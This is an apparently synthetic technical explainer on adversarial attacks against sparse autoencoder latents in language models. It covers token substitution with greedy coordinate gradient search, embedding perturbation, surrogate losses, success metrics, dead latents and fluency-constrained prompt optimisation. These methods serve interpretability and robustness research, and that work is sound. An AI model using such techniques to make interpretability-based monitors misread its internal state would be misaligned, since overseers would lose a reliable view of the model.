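# Token substitution and embedding perturbation attacks on sparse autoencoder latents in language models

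## Tokens, embeddings and sparse autoencoder latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. It approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called a dictionary. The weights in that sum are the SAE's latents. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept, so that a latent for French would be positive when the text is in French and zero otherwise. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models turned to SAEs because many single neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity, which makes neurons poor units of analysis.

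An adversary can try to break the match between a latent and its concept by looking for an input that activates the latent when the concept is absent, or deactivates it when the concept is clearly present. In a token substitution attack, the adversary replaces or adds tokens, so the result is still text. In an embedding perturbation attack, the adversary leaves the text unchanged and adds a small optimised vector to its embeddings, the vectors into which the model first converts the tokens. Both attacks act at the start of the model's computation, some way before the latents are computed.

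### From text to the residual stream

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 2, a family of openly released models from Google DeepMind, has a vocabulary of 256,128 entries according to its technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024). The model then looks up each token's embedding in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. In Gemma 2, the embedding is a vector of 2,304 numbers in the version with 2 billion parameters and 3,584 in the version with 9 billion. A token has the same embedding wherever it appears in the text.

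From there the model carries one vector per token position through its layers (26 in the smaller Gemma 2 model, 42 in the 9-billion-parameter one). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. In these models, attention layers move information only from earlier positions to later ones, so a change to a single token can alter the vectors at every position after it.

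Some writers also call residual stream vectors "embeddings", as Elhage and colleagues point out. We need to distinguish the two when discussing attacks on the input, so here "embedding" means only the vector looked up for a token, before any layer has run.

### The encoder and the decoder

Let $h$ be the residual stream vector at one layer and one token position. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, write the SAE as two equations:

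$$z = \phi(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ has one row for each latent. Each row is a direction in activation space, and its dot product with $h$, plus a bias, is the latent's pre-activation. The function $\phi$ sets most of the pre-activations to zero, which gives the sparse code $z$. The decoder matrix has one column for each latent. The decoder multiplies each column by that latent's value in $z$ and adds the results to get $\hat{h}$, an approximation of $h$.

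SAE training balances accurate reconstruction against sparsity. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, used a loss that adds the squared reconstruction error to a penalty on the number of non-zero latents. This training does not change the language model, and the model's output does not depend on the SAE unless someone replaces $h$ with $\hat{h}$. An attack can therefore scramble the latents while leaving the model's output nearly the same.

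An SAE's code has far more entries than the activation vector it describes. SAEs in Gemma Scope have between about 16,000 and 1 million latents. A common size for the 9-billion-parameter model is 131,072 latents, about 37 for every dimension of the residual stream. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) reports SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. The newer Gemma Scope 2 covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, 2026).

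Earlier papers used "feature" both for the entries of the code and for the concepts that the model supposedly represents. Lieberum and colleagues called the entries "latents" to separate the two, because an entry may not correspond to a concept in the model. An attack that switches on a latent moves the activation along a direction that the SAE learned, but this alone does not show that the model now represents the concept named in the latent's label.

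Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. In their experiments, up to 90% of latents died when they took no countermeasures, but they reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE. Their definition of dead concerns ordinary text, so an input designed to activate a dead latent might still succeed.

### When a latent counts as active

A latent is active when its value in $z$ is above zero. The minimum pre-activation this requires depends on $\phi$, for which three choices are common.

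ReLU, the original choice, replaces negative pre-activations with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so any positive pre-activation makes the latent active. TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations at each token position and sets the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues found that the ones it keeps are almost never negative at reasonable values of $k$, and their code also applies a ReLU. So does the encoder in *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of TopK SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. JumpReLU gives each latent its own positive threshold, learned during training. It sets pre-activations below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged.

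The table applies each rule to the same four invented pre-activations, −0.4, 0.2, 1.1 and 3.0.

| Activation function | Values after it | Active latents |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0, 0.2, 1.1, 3.0 | 3 |
| TopK with k = 1 | 0, 0, 0, 3.0 | 1 |
| JumpReLU with all thresholds at 1 | 0, 0, 1.1, 3.0 | 2 |

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) argue for a threshold in *Jumping Ahead*. When a concept is absent, its latent's pre-activation is usually low but sometimes positive, and a ReLU lets these small false positives through. Lowering the bias would remove them but would also understate the latent's value whenever the concept is present. A separate threshold removes the small values and leaves the large ones unchanged.

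The activation function determines what an attacker must change to flip a latent. Under ReLU and JumpReLU, a latent's status depends only on its own pre-activation. Under TopK, it also depends on the other latents' pre-activations. In the example, raising the third pre-activation from 1.1 to 3.1 switches off the fourth latent, even though the fourth pre-activation has not changed. Under JumpReLU, raising a pre-activation from 0.2 to 0.9 does not change $z$, and raising it further to 1.1 makes the latent's value jump from zero to 1.1. These jumps also complicate the choice of a success test, because a value that stays flat and then jumps gives an optimiser little guidance. Li and colleagues attacked JumpReLU SAEs on two Gemma 2 models and TopK SAEs on Llama 3 8B.

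### Superposition

Superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, is one possible explanation for why a small change to the input would disturb unrelated latents. Only $n$ directions can be mutually perpendicular in $n$ dimensions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$, and a network can use these if it tolerates some overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features occurred often, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

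The price is interference. If $h$ is a sum of concept directions $v_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and all the directions have length one, then the dot product of $h$ with direction $v_j$ gives

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \, (v_j^\top v_i)$$

The first term is the concept's own strength, and the sum is the interference from all the other concepts. In the pentagon, moving a distance of 1 along one direction changes the readings of its two neighbours by about +0.31 each and those of the other two directions by about −0.81 each. With many dimensions, the individual overlaps are much smaller, but there are many more of them.

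The same arithmetic applies to an SAE, because the encoder is linear before it applies $\phi$. Adding a vector $\delta$ to $h$ changes the pre-activation of latent $i$ by exactly $w_i^\top \delta$, where $w_i$ is that latent's row of $W_{enc}$. The 131,072 rows of $W_{enc}$ cannot all be perpendicular in 3,584 dimensions, so hardly any $\delta$ changes the pre-activation of only one latent.

Interference between concepts does limited harm on ordinary text, because few concepts are present at once and each one only slightly activates the others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains that negative biases can then suppress this interference, as long as the total stays bounded. The mathematical results that make it plausible to pack many concepts into fewer dimensions guarantee recovery with high probability under random conditions, but not under adversarial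 ones. An adversary can choose a combination of concepts for which the small interference terms all add up in the same direction.

Experimental support for this account comes mostly from outside language models. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to tell classes apart through a narrow layer. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations found by an optimiser were close to those predicted from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be the identical direction). In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class directions also predicted which other classes an attack would disturb, with a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had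 two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but explicitly do not claim that it is necessary. They worked mainly with final classification layers, where the directions are known in advance, and had only preliminary results for directions found by SAEs. Superposition is therefore a plausible but not established cause of vulnerability in language model latents.

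### Adversarial inputs and white-box access

In image classification, an adversarial input is within a fixed small distance of an ordinary input and changes the classifier's answer, although a person would give both the same label. An SAE doesn't output a single answer, so Li and colleagues define adversarial inputs by meaning instead. Two inputs that mean nearly the same should have similar latents, and two unrelated inputs should have different ones. An input is adversarial if it violates either expectation.

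Nobody can measure distance in meaning directly, so Li and colleagues count token edits, assuming that a small edit changes the meaning only a little. This assumption is the weakest part of the definition, because inserting one "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If an edit changes what the text says, the latents should change too, and that change is not evidence of fragility. A budget, which limits how far the attacker may change the input, is therefore a substitute for judging whether the two inputs still mean the same thing.

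Most of these attacks also assume white-box access, meaning that the adversary can read the model's weights and compute gradients through them. A gradient gives the rate at which a chosen quantity changes as each number in the input increases slightly. To attack a latent this way, the adversary needs the weights of both the model and the SAE. Google DeepMind has published both for Gemma 2, which is one reason so much of this research uses it. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for editing text so that chosen latents activate, contrasts white-box attacks with black-box methods, which work without access to the model's internals, for instance by asking a capable language model to suggest rewrites. Black-box methods can succeed when the context reveals what the latent responds to, but they don't find the edits that activate it most.

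### Where an attacker can intervene

Along the route from text to latent there are two places where an attacker can change the input: the token sequence, and the embedding vectors that the model looks up from it. (One can also edit the residual stream or the latents by hand, as researchers do when they steer a model, but that is an intervention in the computation and not an attack through the input.)

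The set of token sequences is finite. A ten-token input to Gemma 2 has 2,561,270 variants that differ in exactly one token, and an attacker with enough time could check them all. With two tokens changed, there are about 3 trillion. Tokens cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so even the smallest possible change to an input may be drastic. Gradients are of little direct use because tokenization is not differentiable. According to *ContextBench*, this discreteness makes it harder to synthesise inputs for a chosen neuron in language than in vision. Token searches get round it by using gradients only to shortlist swaps, which they then test exactly.

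Embeddings are continuous. In the smaller Gemma 2 model, the same ten-token input becomes 23,040 real numbers, and the attacker can shift each of them by any amount, up to a limit on the size of the added vector. The gradient gives a useful direction for all the numbers at once. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) recounts that earlier researchers therefore attacked word embeddings when they could not run gradient methods on text. But only 256,128 points in the space of 2,304-number vectors are token embeddings, so almost every perturbed embedding corresponds to no text.

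Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ has the same effect on the model as adding $e_b - e_a$ to the embedding at that position, where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the two tokens' rows in the embedding table. An attacker who could add any vector could therefore reproduce every token substitution and make many other changes. Real embedding attacks limit the added vector, and $e_b - e_a$ may be much longer than the limit allows. In that case, neither attacker can make every change that the other can.

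Token substitution and embedding perturbation may affect the same latents, because both changes pass through the same layers and the same encoder. If overlapping directions make a latent vulnerable, they should make it vulnerable to both. But Lieberum and colleagues trained their SAEs on activations from text, and a perturbed embedding can produce residual stream activations that no text produces. A latent that misfires on those activations might still behave correctly on every possible prompt.

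## Measuring success against a latent

An attack needs a goal that a program can compute, and the same goal can serve whether the attacker swaps tokens or perturbs embeddings. Li and colleagues write it as an optimisation problem. Let $x_1$ be the original input, $x_1'$ the attacked version, and $z_1$ and $z_1'$ their sparse codes. The attacker solves

$$\max_{x_1'} \; d_z(z_1, z_1') \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_x(x_1, x_1') \le \epsilon$$

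where $d_z$ measures how far apart two codes are and $\epsilon$ is the budget. In a token attack, $d_x$ counts token edits. In an embedding attack, it would be the size of the added vector, and the rest of the problem stays the same.

An SAE computes a code at every token position, so the attacker also has to choose which code to read. Li and colleagues append the words "The previous sentence is about" to each input and read the latents at the last position, where they expect the model to represent the meaning of the text.

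### The possible goals

The formula above describes an untargeted attack, in which any change to the latents counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a second input $x_2$ with an unrelated meaning and minimises $d_z(z_1', z_2)$ instead, to make the latents resemble those of $x_2$. Either kind of attack can aim at all the latents together or at a single latent, which the attacker tries to activate or deactivate.

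| | Whole population | One latent |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Make the most active latents differ from those of the original input | Activate a latent with one of the lowest values on the original, or deactivate one with one of the highest |
| Targeted | Make the most active latents match those of the target input | Activate a latent that is active on the target but not on the original, or deactivate one that is active on the original but not on the target |

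For a single latent, "targeted" describes only how the attacker chose it. The choice still matters a good deal, because if a latent is active on $x_2$, some real text can activate it.

Li and colleagues count four scenarios here, one for each cell. They counted eight in the first version of the paper, titled *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025), because they treated replacing a token and appending tokens as separate cases.

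### Concept overlap

For the whole population, the measure is concept overlap, the share of the $k$ most active latents that two inputs have in common:

$$\text{overlap}(z_i, z_j) = \frac{|I_k(z_i) \cap I_k(z_j)|}{k}$$

$I_k(z)$ is the set of the $k$ most active latents in $z$, and the distance $d_z$ is one minus the overlap. If $k$ is 10 and the two sets share 3 latents, the overlap is 30% and the distance is 0.7. A targeted attack that brings two more of the target's latents into the top ten raises the overlap to 50%.

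Li and colleagues set $k$ to the number of latents active on $x_2$, so it varies from pair to pair. If $x_2$ activates 10 latents and $x_1'$ activates 50, a latent active on both doesn't count if it ranks below tenth on $x_1'$. The order and sizes of the values within each list make no difference.

Other researchers use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared latents by the number that appear in either list. If the lists for two inputs each have 10 latents and share 3, the Jaccard index is 3/17, or about 18%, while the concept overlap is 30%.

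Both numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline, because unrelated texts often share some latents. Li and colleagues kept only pairs whose overlap was below 30% before the attack (35% for the smaller Gemma 2 model). Some of the shared latents probably respond to the same words appended to the end of every input.

Ordinary edits also change the latents a lot. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared the latents active on a noun in a short sentence such as "This is a shovel" with those active on the same noun after adding up to five adjectives before it. They expected the noun's latents to stay active, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Typically, 20% to 60% of them switched off, and the losses grew with the number of adjectives. Their main results come from the smallest Gemma 3 model, but the trend was similar in models of up to 27 billion parameters.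 An untargeted attack that removes 40% of the active latents may therefore have no more effect than a harmless adjective, so its result needs to be compared with ordinary edits of the same size.

### The on/off test

For a single latent with index $t$, Li and colleagues use a distance that is either 0 or 1:

$$d_z = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if latent } t \text{ is active on exactly one of the two inputs} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

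The attack success rate is the share of attempts that flip the latent in the intended direction.

An on/off test counts any flip as a full success for an attacker, even if the latent's pre-activation barely crossed the threshold. Bolik and colleagues examined latents that a single adjective had switched off. Among those that had been active at an earlier layer, about 80% had a pre-activation near zero on the noun and few were strongly negative, so most had fallen only slightly below the threshold.

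### Surrogate losses

Neither test has a useful gradient. If the attacker shifts an embedding slightly, all the pre-activations shift slightly, but the overlap stays at 30% until one latent overtakes another at the bottom of the top ten, and then it jumps. The gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, and the same holds for the on/off test. Optimising the latent's value $z^{(t)}$ instead does not help an attacker who wants to activate it, because an inactive latent's value stays at zero after any small change.

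Li and colleagues therefore compute gradients from a surrogate loss on the pre-activations, $\tilde{z} = W_{enc}h + b_{enc}$, which change smoothly with the input. For the whole population, the surrogate is the cosine similarity between two pre-activation vectors:

$$\cos(\tilde{z}_1', \tilde{z}_2) = \frac{\tilde{z}_1' \cdot \tilde{z}_2}{\|\tilde{z}_1'\| \, \|\tilde{z}_2\|}$$

A targeted attack raises this similarity. An untargeted attack lowers the similarity between $\tilde{z}_1'$ and $\tilde{z}_1$.

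The surrogate can give a different result from the test it replaces. Suppose an SAE has four latents, with pre-activations (2, 3, −4, −4) on the attacked input and (3, 2, −4, −4) on the target. The cosine similarity is 44/45, or 0.98, mostly because of the two latents that are inactive on both inputs. With $k = 1$, a different latent is active on each input, so the overlap is zero. In a real SAE, nearly all the latents are inactive on any given input, so they could contribute a large part of the cosine similarity. This is a good reason to use the surrogate only for gradients and to choose between candidate inputs by their actual overlap, as Li and colleagues do.

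For a single latent, the surrogate is the log-softmax of its pre-activation:

$$\ell_t = \log \frac{\exp(\tilde{z}^{(t)})}{\sum_j \exp(\tilde{z}^{(j)})}$$

The softmax turns the pre-activations into positive shares $p_j$ that add up to one, and $\ell_t$ is the logarithm of the target latent's share. The attacker raises it to activate the latent and lowers it to deactivate the latent. (Li and colleagues' table of losses has the plain $z$ in this formula, but their text places both losses in the continuous space before the sparsifying function.)

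To see how an inactive latent still gives a signal, take the earlier example of four pre-activations (−0.4, 0.2, 1.1 and 3.0) under JumpReLU with all thresholds at 1, and suppose that the attacker wants to activate the first latent. Raising its pre-activation from −0.4 to 0 leaves its value at zero, and the on/off test still reports failure. But $\ell_t$ rises from −3.62 to −3.23. If the latent had started much lower, at −5, the same increase of 0.4 would have raised $\ell_t$ from −8.19 to −7.79, which is about as much. The reason is visible in the gradient with respect to the residual stream vector:

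$$\nabla_h \ell_t = w_t - \sum_j p_j w_j$$

Here $w_j$ is the encoder row of latent $j$. The target latent's row appears in the gradient at nearly full strength no matter how far the latent is below its threshold. But the gradient only gives a direction, and the budget may not allow enough movement to reach the threshold.

The sum in the formula pushes down the latents that currently have the highest pre-activations. Under TopK, this helps activate the target, since a latent becomes active by displacing others. Under JumpReLU, it doesn't help and may use up part of the budget.

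The on/off test is also a poor way to choose between candidates. If an attacker tries 100 token swaps and none activates the latent, all 100 get the same score. Li and colleagues instead select candidates by the latent's rank among all latents. In one of their examples, a single swap moves a latent from rank 9,715 to rank 9. A rank like 9,715 only makes sense for pre-activations, because thousands of inactive latents would otherwise tie at zero. Under TopK, a latent is active when its rank is $k$ or better and its pre-activation is positive. Rank is a less reliable guide to whether a latent is active under JumpReLU, because each latent has its own threshold. A latent with a pre-activation of 2 and a threshold of 3 is inactive, although it outranks an active latent with a pre-activation of 1 and a threshold of 0.5.

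### Searching through an inserted SAE

The surrogates compute the loss before the sparsifying function. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how passing through the whole SAE affects gradients. They replaced $h$ in the forward pass with a pretrained SAE's reconstruction $\hat{h}$. They then ran greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a token search that uses gradients to shortlist swaps, for 500 steps with and without the SAE. The search targeted the model's outputs, not a latent.

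At each step they took the gradient for every token the search could change. The table gives averages over more than 200 paired runs per model. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in these gradients. The last row shows how much stronger the strongest direction is than the next.

| Measurement | Llama 8B, no SAE | Llama 8B, with SAE | Gemma 9B, no SAE | Gemma 9B, with SAE |
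|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of successive gradients | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Attack loss | 0.82 | 1.08 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Effective rank | 1.88 | 1.72 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| Ratio of the two largest singular values | 24 | 28 | 8 | 8 |

With the SAE in place, the gradient changed less from step to step, and the search ended at a loss 31% higher on Llama and 62% higher on Gemma. Saiyed and colleagues conclude that the SAE concentrates the gradient into fewer directions and makes the search stall. The first two rows support a stall on both models, but the concentration is significant only on Llama, where it is small.

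The higher loss has other possible explanations. Inserting an SAE changes the model, so the two losses in each pair come from different models, and one may start higher. Successive gradients will also look alike whenever the search changes few tokens between steps.

The result doesn't carry over directly to attacks on latents. An attacker who optimises pre-activations leaves the model's forward pass unchanged, and the gradient doesn't pass through the sparsifying function. An attacker who optimised the code $z$ would face a similar narrowing, because only active latents pass a gradient back.

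### Checking that the model has barely changed

An attack reveals a weakness in the SAE only if the model itself barely changes, since otherwise the latents should change too. During the search, Li and colleagues impose only the token budget, and they check afterwards whether the model barely changed.

One check is to compare the model's outputs. Li and colleagues had the model complete the phrase "The previous sentence is about", appended to both the original and the attacked input, and read the resulting summaries by hand. The swapped tokens rarely appeared in them. However, summaries can differ by chance between runs, and similar summaries can come from quite different internal states.

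A stricter check compares the activations directly, for instance by the length of the difference $\delta$ between the two residual stream vectors. This length sets a limit on what an attack can do. Under JumpReLU, an inactive latent with pre-activation $\tilde{z}^{(t)}$ and threshold $\theta_t$ can become active only if

$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{\theta_t - \tilde{z}^{(t)}}{\|w_t\|}$$

A latent that starts far below its threshold can become active only if the activation moves a long way or the latent's encoder row has a large norm. An attack that turns on such latents has probably changed the activation substantially, so a claim that the model barely changed can only mean that the change did not affect the content of interest.

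Li and colleagues test for this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's activations to detect one concept, such as whether a headline is about business. They trained one probe for each combination of model and dataset, and each reached at least 90% accuracy on the original inputs. They then ran each probe on 600 attacked inputs, and the rate at which the probes missed the concept rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. Based on this evidence, they claim in the revised paper that the attacks leave the model's activations largely intact. In the first version, they had made this claim about the model's outputs.

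The probes support a narrower claim, that one broad concept per dataset survives the swap. They would not detect a new concept that the swap added. In one example, replacing "sales" with "defenses" in the business headline "Federated sales decline in August" raises its overlap with a sports headline from 27% to 61%. "Defenses" is also a sports word, so some of the new latents may be correct, but a probe for business news could not show whether they are.

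### Dead latents

A failed attack on a dead latent, one that never activates on ordinary text, is weak evidence of how robust the working latents are. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe two ways for a latent to be dead. Its pre-activation can be negative on every input or, in a TopK SAE, it can be positive but never among the $k$ largest.

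They trace much of the problem to the average activation vector $\mu$. A latent's pre-activation, leaving out the bias, is the sum of a constant and a part that varies with the input:

$$w_i \cdot h = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (h - \mu)$$

If $\mu$ is large compared with the variation around it, a latent whose row points away from $\mu$ has a large negative constant that no input overcomes. With identical SAE settings, almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, an older language model, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, so a high death rate is avoidable on those models. However, an attacker usually has to work with SAEs that someone else trained.

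A dead latent gets no gradient during SAE training because the training loss depends on it only through the sparsifying function. The surrogate loss avoids that function, so an attacker gets a gradient for a dead latent and can keep raising its pre-activation without ever activating it. During optimisation, this looks the same as slow progress on a live latent.

Dead latents can badly distort a success rate. Suppose an attacker picks latents at random and can activate every live latent but no dead one. The success rate would be 93% if 7% of latents were dead, as Gao and colleagues found in their largest SAE, but 10% if 90% were dead, as they found when they took no measures to prevent them.

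Li and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to activate the latents with the lowest values on the original input. These attempts consistently failed, and they consider dead latents the most likely reason. But the lowest of 131,072 pre-activations are also the furthest from becoming active, so a one-token edit might fail to activate even a live latent in that position. Deactivation has the opposite problem with latents that are active on almost every input.

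The remedy is to test only latents known to work. One can run the SAE over a large body of text and drop latents that never activate, but the result depends on how much text one uses. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on synthetic data, checked for dead latents over 1 million samples and found that some apparently dead ones did activate, but too rarely for the counting window. The targeted scenario avoids the problem for activation attacks, since each chosen latent is active on $x_2$. For deactivation, one can start from a text that strongly activates the latent, as Li and colleagues did with latents from Neuronpedia, a public online catalogue of SAE latents with labels and example texts. Anyone who reports a success rate should also say how they chose the latents and how much text they used to rule out dead ones.

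## Searching over token substitutions

An attacker who has a surrogate loss for a latent must then find tokens that improve it. Testing every possible swap is slow even for a short text, so most token substitution attacks use greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced GCG to control a model's outputs, but the search works for any quantity that has a gradient with respect to the embeddings, including a latent's pre-activation.

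### Scoring every swap from one gradient

Let $J$ be the quantity the attacker wants to increase, and suppose that position $i$ in the text holds token $a$. One forward and one backward pass give $g_i$, the gradient of $J$ with respect to the embedding at that position. Replacing $a$ with token $b$ moves the embedding by $e_b - e_a$, so the first-order estimate of the change in $J$ is

$$s_i(b) = (e_b - e_a)^\top g_i$$

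Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, with $e_a = (1, 0)$, $e_b = (0, 2)$ and $g_i = (0.5, 1)$. The swap moves the embedding by $(-1, 2)$, so the score is $-0.5 + 2 = 1.5$. To score the whole vocabulary at a position, the attacker multiplies the embedding table by $g_i$. One backward pass is enough to score every single-token swap in the text, because it gives the gradient at every position.

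Many papers describe this calculation with one-hot vectors, which have one entry per vocabulary token, all zero except for a one at the current token. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains why. Looking up a row of the embedding table has no gradient, but multiplying the table by a one-hot vector gives the same row and is differentiable. The gradient with respect to the one-hot vector has the entry $e_b^\top g_i$ for each token $b$, and the score above is the entry for $b$ minus the entry for $a$. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2017) used this difference to choose which character to change in the input to a text classifier. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that models handle badly, treats one-hot gradients and embedding gradients as two different ways of estimating the loss, but by the chain rule they give the same scores.

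### One iteration of GCG

GCG repeats five steps:

1. Run the model forward and backward once on the current text to get the gradient at each position the attacker may change.
2. At each of these positions, score the whole vocabulary and shortlist the $m$ best tokens.
3. Build $B$ candidate texts. For each one, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
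4. Run the model on all $B$ candidates and compute the actual loss of each.
5. Keep the candidate with the best loss as the current text for the next iteration.

In step 2, GCG ranks tokens by $e_b^\top g_i$. It leaves out the $e_a$ term, which doesn't affect the shortlist because it is the same for every replacement at a given position. Zou and colleagues let the search change 20 tokens and ran 500 iterations with $m = 256$ and $B = 512$, so each iteration drew its 512 candidates from $20 \times 256 = 5{,}120$ shortlisted swaps.

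GCG adopts the best candidate in the batch even if its loss is higher than the current text's, which occasionally helps the search escape a local minimum.

### Why the search tests its candidates

The score assumes that $J$ changes at a constant rate from $e_a$ to $e_b$. But a gradient describes only very small movements, while a token swap jumps to a distant point, and many non-linear layers follow. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) gives this mismatch between continuous gradients and discrete tokens as the reason for checking each candidate's loss.

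Take an invented latent with a pre-activation of 0.5 and a JumpReLU threshold of 1.5, and three possible swaps:

| Swap | Predicted change | Actual change | Predicted pre-activation | Actual pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0 | −0.3 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| B | +1.4 | +0.6 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| C | +0.9 | +1.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

According to the scores, A and B will activate the latent and C will fall just short, but only C activates it. An attacker who trusted the scores would choose A and lower the pre-activation. Running the model on all three tokens takes three forward passes and would show that C is best. But if the shortlist held only two tokens, C would not be on it and would never be tested. The shortlist therefore has to be much longer than it would be if the scores were accurate.

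According to *GlitchMiner*, HotFlip tests one candidate per iteration, while the later methods AutoPrompt and GCG test large batches to compensate for inaccurate scores. AutoPrompt tests replacements at one position chosen in advance, whereas GCG spreads its batch over all the positions. Zou and colleagues found that GCG did far better than AutoPrompt with the same number of tests per iteration.

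### The version for SAE latents

Li and colleagues changed GCG in three ways to attack latents. They take gradients from the surrogate loss but choose among candidates by overlap or rank. They accept the best candidate only if it improves on the current text. They also allow only one token to change, so for an input of $n$ tokens they run $n + 1$ attacks, one for each position and one that appends a token to the end. The appended token starts as the token the model would have generated next.

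Each attack fixes its position in advance, so every iteration replaces the token at the same position. The attacks therefore lack the feature that distinguished GCG from AutoPrompt, which was searching over all positions at each step. Li and colleagues set $m$ to 300, so each iteration considers about 0.1% of Gemma 2's vocabulary.

If no candidate improves on the current text, the text, gradient and shortlist all stay the same, so the next iteration draws from the same 300 tokens. Ten such iterations with 100 random draws each would try about 289 of them. The search reaches other parts of the vocabulary only after it accepts a swap, because the gradient at the new token produces a new shortlist. Extra iterations therefore help an attack much more if it has already started to succeed.

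### What a search costs

Li and colleagues recommend 10 or 30 iterations and batches of 100 or 200, depending on the goal. The table gives the number of candidate texts the model must process. The last column is for a 15-token input, which requires 16 attacks.

| Goal | Iterations | Batch size | Candidates per attack | Candidates per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All latents, targeted | 30 | 200 | 6,000 | 96,000 |
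| All latents, untargeted | 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 32,000 |
| One latent | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 16,000 |

Each iteration also needs one forward and one backward pass for the gradient. Li and colleagues attack five latents per input, so the last row comes to 80,000 candidates. They chose these settings to suit a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory, and expect that more memory or iterations would strengthen the attacks.

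Some of this computation is avoidable. The SAE they used for their main results reads layer 30 of a 42-layer model, so each forward pass can stop there. The model can also reuse its computation for the tokens before the swap, because the swap cannot affect them.

With a one-token budget, an exhaustive search is also possible. Testing every swap on a 15-token input would take about 4.1 million forward passes, 43 times as many as the targeted search over all latents. However, each forward pass gives the values of all the latents at once, while GCG has to be rerun for each latent. Running every swap once and recording the results would therefore take less compute for an attacker interested in more than about 256 latents on the same input. An exhaustive search on even a few inputs would also measure how many successful swaps the shortlists miss.

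*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the backward pass with a linear prediction of the gradient from the model's hidden states. In a one-step attack on embeddings, where the backward pass is a large part of the compute, this produced 532% more successful attacks per unit of time, although a smaller share of attempts succeeded. The method would speed up GCG less, because GCG computes one gradient for every 100 to 500 forward passes, so the backward pass is only a small part of its compute.

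### Evolutionary prompt optimisation

GCG places no value on readable text. One of the swaps found by Li and colleagues changes "Office Depot" to "Office UITableView", a name from programming that no journalist would write in a headline. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) extended GCG to produce more natural text. Their method, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), maximises

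$$J_\lambda(x) = f(x) + \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $f(x)$ is the activation the attacker wants to raise and $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that a language model gives to token $x_i$ after the tokens before it. The sum, divided by $n$, is the average log-probability of the text. Its negative is the cross-entropy, which is low for predictable text. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much activation the search will give up for fluency. With $\lambda = 0$ and a single prompt, EPO is the same as GCG.

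An EPO result on Pythia-12B, an openly released language model, shows the effect of $\lambda$. For one neuron in layer 12, EPO found a text ending in "has not escaped entirely un", with an activation of 4.61 and a cross-entropy of about 4.0. It also found a string of fragments with an activation of 6.78 and a cross-entropy of about 9.6. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the string of fragments scores 5.8 and the more fluent text scores 4.2. At $\lambda = 1$, the order reverses, with scores of −2.8 and 0.6. The two texts tie at a $\lambda$ of about 0.39.

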